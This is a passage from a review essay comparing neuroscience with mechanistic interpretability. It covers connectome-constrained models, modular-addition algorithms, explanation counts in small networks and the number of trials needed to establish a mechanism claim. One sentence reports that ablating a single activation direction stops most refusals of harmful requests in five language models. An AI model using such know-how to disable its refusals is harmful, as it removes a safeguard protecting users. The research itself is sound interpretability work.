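Most circuits have no theory as specific as the ring attractor, but a connectome can still constrain a trained network. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network with the measured connections of 64 cell types in the fly's motion pathways. The connectome doesn't give the electrical properties of the neurons or the strength of each synapse, so they found those by training the network to detect motion in videos.

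Lappalainen and colleagues trained the network without recordings of neural activity, but its predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. In this case, the wiring and the task were enough to predict the responses of many of the cells. The method depends on choosing the right task, which is easier for a motion pathway than for most of the brain. They also found that the method is more likely to work when each neuron connects to few others, as is common in real brains.

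Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied the case where the task is unknown. They simulated a "teacher" network to stand in for the brain, and gave a "student" network the teacher's synaptic weights but not the properties of its individual neurons. They then trained the student to reproduce the activity of some of the teacher's neurons and tested whether it predicted the activity of the others.

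The weights alone often left the activity largely undetermined. For example, if a single neuron excites itself through a connection with a weight of 0.9 and its gain is 1, 35 percent of its activity remains after ten steps. If the wiring diagram is the same but the gain is 0.5, the effective weight is 0.45 and only 0.03 percent remains.

Recordings from a small subset of neurons removed most of this uncertainty. The number needed depended on the dimension of the network's activity, not its number of neurons, so a large circuit with low-dimensional activity may need few recordings. Researchers can also use the theory to identify the most informative neurons to record. Without the connectome, a student could match the recorded neurons and still mispredict the rest, as happened with the unconstrained models of the simulated zebrafish.

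Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's student network had the teacher network's exact weights and the right form of equation for each neuron, which is more than a real connectome provides.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome usually gives the number of synapses between two neurons, which is only a rough guide to the connection's strength. Whether a synapse excites or inhibits depends on its chemical transmitter and the receiving cell's receptors, which investigators have to identify separately. The diagram also omits the ion channels that determine how a neuron responds to its input, and the neuromodulators that can change many cells at once. These omissions matter because most of the simulated lobster circuits failed to produce the right rhythm, even though they differed only in the strengths of their synapses and the properties of their cells.

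A connectome also shows the wiring at only one moment, typically in one animal, and experience can change how areas interact. Chen and colleagues' mice had felt the pole with their right whiskers, and whenever one hemisphere dominated, it was the left. When the researchers trained other mice with the pole on the left, the right hemisphere drove the left one instead.

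## Applying the same reasoning to artificial networks

An investigator studying an artificial network starts with a complete wiring diagram, including the exact strength of every connection. They can record every unit, change any of them, undo the change, and rerun the same input with nothing else different. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains networks by their internal computations, therefore tests how hard the inverse problem is when no data are missing. Some difficulty remains because the investigator still has to choose how to describe the network's steps, and a language model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try.

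### Addition on a circle

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number $n$. On a clock, where $n = 12$, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so $10 + 3 = 1$. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on modular addition with $n = 113$, using 30 percent of the possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to add the other pairs correctly too, and the team worked out how it did so.

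The network places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_ka$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/n$. The network then finds the position of the sum using two identities from trigonometry (leaving out the subscript):

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb.$$

Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ a score, roughly the sum of $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$ over all the circles, which is highest for the correct answer.

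For $10 + 3$ on a clock with $k=1$, the two angles are 300 and 90 degrees, and the points are $(0.5, -0.87)$ and $(0, 1)$. The identities give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5, which is the point at 30 degrees, where the 1 is. The correct answer scores 1, but its neighbours, 0 and 2, score 0.87. Adding a circle with $k=5$ separates them, because on that circle the correct answer still scores 1 but its neighbours score −0.87. The totals are then 2 for the correct answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other number.

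The trained network relied on five frequencies, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for most claims about brain circuits. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the loss on new pairs fell to a fifth of its previous value.

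### One algorithm or two

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar transformers with $n=59$. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply signals, and the other had fixed attention, which can only add them. They concluded that the first used the algorithm above, which they named the Clock, and the second used a different one, the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out, the average is

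$$\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Bigl(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Bigr),$$

a point inside the circle at half the required angle, or directly opposite it. The next layer doubles the angle, which removes that ambiguity, and the score for each answer becomes $|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}|\cos w(a+b-c)$.

On the 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 average to $(0.25, 0.07)$, which is at 15 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, which is the answer 1, as before. But the correct answer scores only 0.26, compared with 0.97 for $7+6$, which also makes 1. The Clock gives both a score of 1. The Pizza fails for 3 and 9, which are opposite each other, because their average is the centre of the circle, which has no angle. With $n=59$ no two numbers are exactly opposite, and the network handled the near-opposite pairs by using several circles. It got 32.8 percent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 percent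 with three.

The two algorithms differ much as the two models of motion detection do, since one multiplies its inputs and the other adds them before applying a nonlinearity. Zhong and colleagues told them apart by checking whether the correct answer's score depended on the distance between $a$ and $b$, and whether small changes to the two inputs had the same effect on the scores. When they restricted the fixed-attention network to one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula explained 75 percent. An investigator who had considered only the Clock might have been satisfied with that fit.

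*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) questions whether these are two algorithms, describing both as versions of a scheme based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Grid-cell modules could identify a position in a corridor in the same way. In the networks, each frequency picks out a group of similar answers instead of an exact remainder, and the correct answer is the one that all the groups share. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of $n$. They found this growth in both of Zhong's types of network and in simpler feedforward networks.

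On that account, the Clock and the Pizza are different implementations of one abstract algorithm. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argued that even the implementations are nearly the same. They analysed all the neurons with a given frequency together, in hundreds of trained networks. The inputs to these neurons formed a filled disc, as the Pizza predicts, in both types of transformer, including the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In a network that received the two numbers separately, the inputs formed a torus, and the disc is a flattened projection of that torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training.

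*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, accepts the remainder scheme as a common framework for the known addition algorithms. Still, Zhong's two networks responded differently to small changes in their inputs, so whether we count one algorithm or two depends on how much detail we include in the definition of "algorithm". The 2023 ablations could not settle this because they tested which frequencies the network uses, and both algorithms use frequencies.

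Llama-3.1-8B, a large language model, solves the same kind of problem in yet another way. It represents months on a circle with 12 positions and weekdays on a circle with seven. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues found that it answers "What month is six months after August?" with the same base-10 addition mechanism it uses for ordinary sums. Someone who knew only the model's tuning would probably expect it to rotate the 12-position circle instead. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) reports that the base-10 mechanism consists of 28 neurons in one layer.

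### A tiny network with thousands of explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards of interpretability single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or (XOR). The network was small enough for them to list every candidate circuit.

The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

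Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", among other formulas. To test whether some neurons carry an intermediate step, such as "A or B", an investigator replaces those neurons' activity with activity from a different input and checks that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The researchers tried two algorithms, and both passed this test perfectly, with 159 successful ways of placing them in the network.

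Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, which fits the idea that harder tasks leave fewer solutions. A network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones also had many explanations, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

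These totals count an algorithm once for each set of neurons it fits, so they don't give the number of different algorithms. The circuit test is also lenient, because a part of the network can pass by computing XOR by itself, even if it isn't the part that does so when the whole network is running. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard that would also require an explanation to justify leaving out the remaining neurons. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, and in their experiments it left more than one. Finding out which algorithm the network uses requires a unique explanation, though predicting or controlling the network may not.

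### The price of establishing a mechanism

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, ask which claims about a mechanism an experiment can establish, and how many trials that takes. They begin with two networks of four noisy units. One is recurrent and the other is a feedforward chain, but at a chosen delay after the input, the output unit has exactly the same probability of being on in both. Integrated information, written $\varphi$, is 0.28 bits in the recurrent network and zero in the chain. One theory identifies $\varphi$ with consciousness. The researchers take no side on that theory, and use $\varphi$ because it depends on the mechanism and can't be inferred from behaviour.

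Setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot distinguish the two networks, however many trials are run. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four reaches the same odds in about four trials. Every recurrent network has a feedforward equivalent of this kind for any single delay, but recording at another delay or from inside the network can distinguish the two.

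The general result concerns claims that some quantity exceeds a threshold. Let $\theta$ be the true mechanism and $\mathcal{H}$ the set of mechanisms for which the claim is false. The information distance is

$$D^* = \max_w\ \inf_{\theta' \in \mathcal{H}}\ \sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P^a_\theta \,\Vert\, P^a_{\theta'}\bigr),$$

where $w_a$ is the share of trials spent on experiment $a$, $P^a_\theta$ is the distribution of its results, and KL measures how much evidence one trial gives, on average, for $\theta$ against $\theta'$. In words, $D^*$ is the evidence per trial against the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false, when the experimenter divides the trials as well as possible. If it is zero, the two mechanisms are equivalent for all the available experiments, and no amount of data can establish the claim. Otherwise, a procedure that is wrong with probability at most $\alpha$,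 and sure to reach a verdict when the claim is true, needs on average at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials.

Suppose the claim is that a certain group of units controls the output on more than 90 percent of inputs, and $\alpha = 0.05$. If the true figure is 95 percent, $D^*$ is 0.0167 and the minimum is about 180 trials. If it is 91 percent, the gap above 90 percent is one-fifth as large, $D^*$ falls to 0.00057, and the minimum rises to about 5,200 trials, 29 times as many.

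Some quantities are worse because a tiny change in the mechanism makes them jump. For example, the size of the smallest group that passes the 90 percent mark can drop from three units to two when the best pair improves from 89.9 to 90.1 percent. Near such a jump, a claim can be true by a wide margin and still take a great deal of effort to establish. Among 5,241 true claims about $\varphi$ in random networks, the effort required at the 99th percentile was 880 times the median.

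### What one unrecorded unit hides

He and colleagues also left one of the four units unrecorded. Mechanisms whose $\varphi$ differed by up to 1.13 bits then produced identical recordings of the other three. The largest possible $\varphi$ for four units is only 1.21 bits, but in the worst case any valid 95 percent interval for it had to be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, no matter how much data was collected.

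A hidden unit's fidelity measures how reliably it computes. With two hidden units, recordings of any length depended only on the product of the two fidelities. Fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 therefore look the same as 0.64 and 0.5, since both products are 0.32. Intervening to set one hidden unit, even once, distinguishes the two cases. The network with one hidden unit had the same kind of ambiguity, because only the product of its two weights affected the output.

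### One task, different numbers of attention heads

The same method applies to language models, which have components called attention heads that move information from one word to another. In one standard task, the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary". Researchers recorded the output of some heads on a second sentence with a different answer, then inserted it while the model processed the first. If this made the second sentence's answer more likely than the first's, those heads carried information about which name to give.

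They did this in ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model with 144 attention heads. The runs differed only in random seed and reached accuracies of 91 to 99 percent. The table shows how many heads were enough to switch the answer on more than 90 percent of sentences.

| Smallest sufficient set | Number of training runs |
|---|---|
| One head | 2 |
| Two heads | 4 |
| Three heads | 3 |
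| Five heads (the smallest set found; no pair was enough) | 1 |

The threshold explains only part of this variation. The best single head switched the answer on 99.4 percent of sentences in one run and on 23.6 percent in another. The results also changed during training. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 percent from step 20,000 onwards, while the best single head's share fell from a peak of 93 percent to 29 percent and the size of the smallest set changed twelve times. The count reflects where the answer travels, so two runs with different counts could still use the same algorithm, as could two runs of the addition network.

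Researchers currently estimate a circuit's accuracy on a batch of sentences and report whether it passes. In six models similar in design to GPT-2 small, this method accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38 percent of the time with 100 sentences and 16 percent of the time with 2,000. The procedure from He and colleagues, which keeps testing until the evidence is strong enough, accepted none of these claims in 3,600 trials.

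They then registered claims about seven larger models in advance and predicted how many interventions each claim would take to test. They established 220 of the 223 claims they tested, and the number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89 percent of these. Establishing that some small set of heads is enough takes far fewer interventions than establishing that no smaller set is, because the first needs only one example. Ruling out every pair of heads took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. They also established that removing a single direction in the activity of five models would stop more than 90 percent of their refusals of harmful requests. This safety claim took only 120 to 200 tests per model.

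### Whether neurons are the right unit

Méloux and colleagues interpreted neurons and He and colleagues counted heads, but neither is obviously the natural unit. The AI company Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are a poor choice because many respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the vision network InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping patterns, each spread across many neurons.

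Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activity $h$ of the first as

$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j d_j, \qquad f_j \ge 0,$$

with as few of the strengths $f_j$ above zero as possible. Each $d_j$ is a pattern across the neurons, called a feature, and there can be many more features than neurons. Nonnegative and costly activity also helps make tuning unique in Dorrell and colleagues' theory, but there the constraints apply to the circuit itself. Here they belong to the investigator's tool, and the features are not unique. Hu and colleagues cite work by Leask and colleagues (2025) on this point, and a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which separately trained autoencoders found different features but much the same subspaces. The pattern is familiar from rotated population codes.

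In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence against neurons. Cammarata attributed the confusing neurons in InceptionV1 mostly to weak tools and to architectural flaws that overloaded its later layers. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after later improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data.

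Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that few of a language model's neurons matter at any moment and that short descriptions can predict when they fire. They kept only the most active 7.8 percent of neurons in selected parts of one model, and its loss rose by 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) repeated this test on 23 models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many for each word or word fragment as the smallest, so an explanation of its behaviour may be longer even if every neuron in the explanation is readable.

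Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds the word "John" to the output in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist, which connects inputs that otherwise seem unrelated. Lehky and Sejnowski used their shape-from-shading network in 1988 to make the same point, that understanding a neuron's role requires looking at its output as well as its input. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the sampled cases. Facts depended on many neurons, but these generally represented related concepts.

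A neuron can therefore fire for unrelated reasons and still have an interpretable effect, which removes much of the apparent conflict with the older observations. This doesn't make neurons the only correct unit of analysis. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but that steering the models' behaviour with neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

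A neuron's label also depends on the test inputs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this about the Goodfire results, since a main purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in untested situations. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse the problem mathematically. They treat naming a neuron as roughly the inverse of training, because it means finding a concept that matches a neuron instead of a network that matches a concept. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, a test set of 1,000 images has about one example, which makes some common measures of the match very unreliable. Yan and colleagues propose resampling the test set and reporting a set of possible labels instead of one.

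### Inferences that both fields make

Hu and colleagues compare neuroscience with interpretability and find that researchers in both fields must make the same inferences. The table follows their list of these inferences, with examples from their paper and from earlier sections.

| Inference | Example from brains | Example from artificial networks |
|---|---|---|
| From a measurement to a property of the system | Unrecorded neurons can make a chain look like a line attractor | The result of swapping activity between inputs varies with how the investigator alters the input |
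| From a visible pattern to the right unit of explanation | Task variables remain decodable from the prefrontal cortex without its selective neurons | A unit's selectivity can be a poor guide to its importance |
| From information that is present to information that the system uses | Many visual areas carry an object's category, but only some predict how people categorise it | Language models encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require |
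| From the effect of an intervention to a component's role | Silencing the song area Nif disrupts a song that survives its permanent loss | After the removal of some attention heads, later components partly compensate |
| From separate roles to their organisation | Silencing one or both hemispheres revealed how they share a movement plan | Researchers trace how several attention heads together identify the right name |
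| From one case to what stays the same | Circuits with very different synapses can produce the same lobster rhythm | An algorithm can persist through training while different heads take it over |

They recommend revisiting the choice of unit after the later steps. In research on modular addition, for example, comparisons of single neurons and attention patterns suggested two algorithms, but researchers found a common scheme when they studied whole groups of neurons.

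### What brain researchers can use

The most practical lesson is to estimate how many trials a claim would need before testing it. He and colleagues point out that in an experiment on a neural circuit, each trial may require another animal rather than another run of a program. An experimenter can name the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false, estimate from pilot data how much evidence each trial would provide against that mechanism, and drop the claim if testing it would take too many animals. A modest claim, such as "at least this much of the effect passes through this area", may be feasible to test when a claim about the exact value isn't.

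Researchers who try an analysis on a system they already understand, such as the microprocessor, can also count how many other explanations pass the same test, as Méloux and colleagues did. If thousands of explanations of a network with six hidden neurons pass a method's test, then passing it is weak evidence that an explanation of a brain area is correct.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) contains a warning for users of connectomes. When the components of a language model are taken to be features instead of neurons, a large weight can join two features that are never active together. Such a weight looks important in a wiring diagram but has no effect in practice. Brains may or may not have similar connections, but recording two strongly connected neurons during natural behaviour would show whether they are ever active together,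 and so whether the connection could matter.

Many methods for studying artificial networks can't be used on brains. No experimenter can copy the exact activity of chosen neurons from one trial into another while keeping everything else the same, or calculate how every output would respond to a tiny change in every input. A network's weights are frozen during testing, whereas an animal learns and its neurons adjust when they lose input. Researchers can also train ten networks that differ only in their random seed, but two animals also differ in their genes and experience, which makes a difference between their circuits harder to explain.

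The findings about neurons transfer even less readily to the brain. Cammarata's results depended on the network's architecture, so readable neurons in one kind of artificial network are not evidence of readable neurons in the cortex. Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses about the world outside the model, and those hypotheses still need their own experiments.
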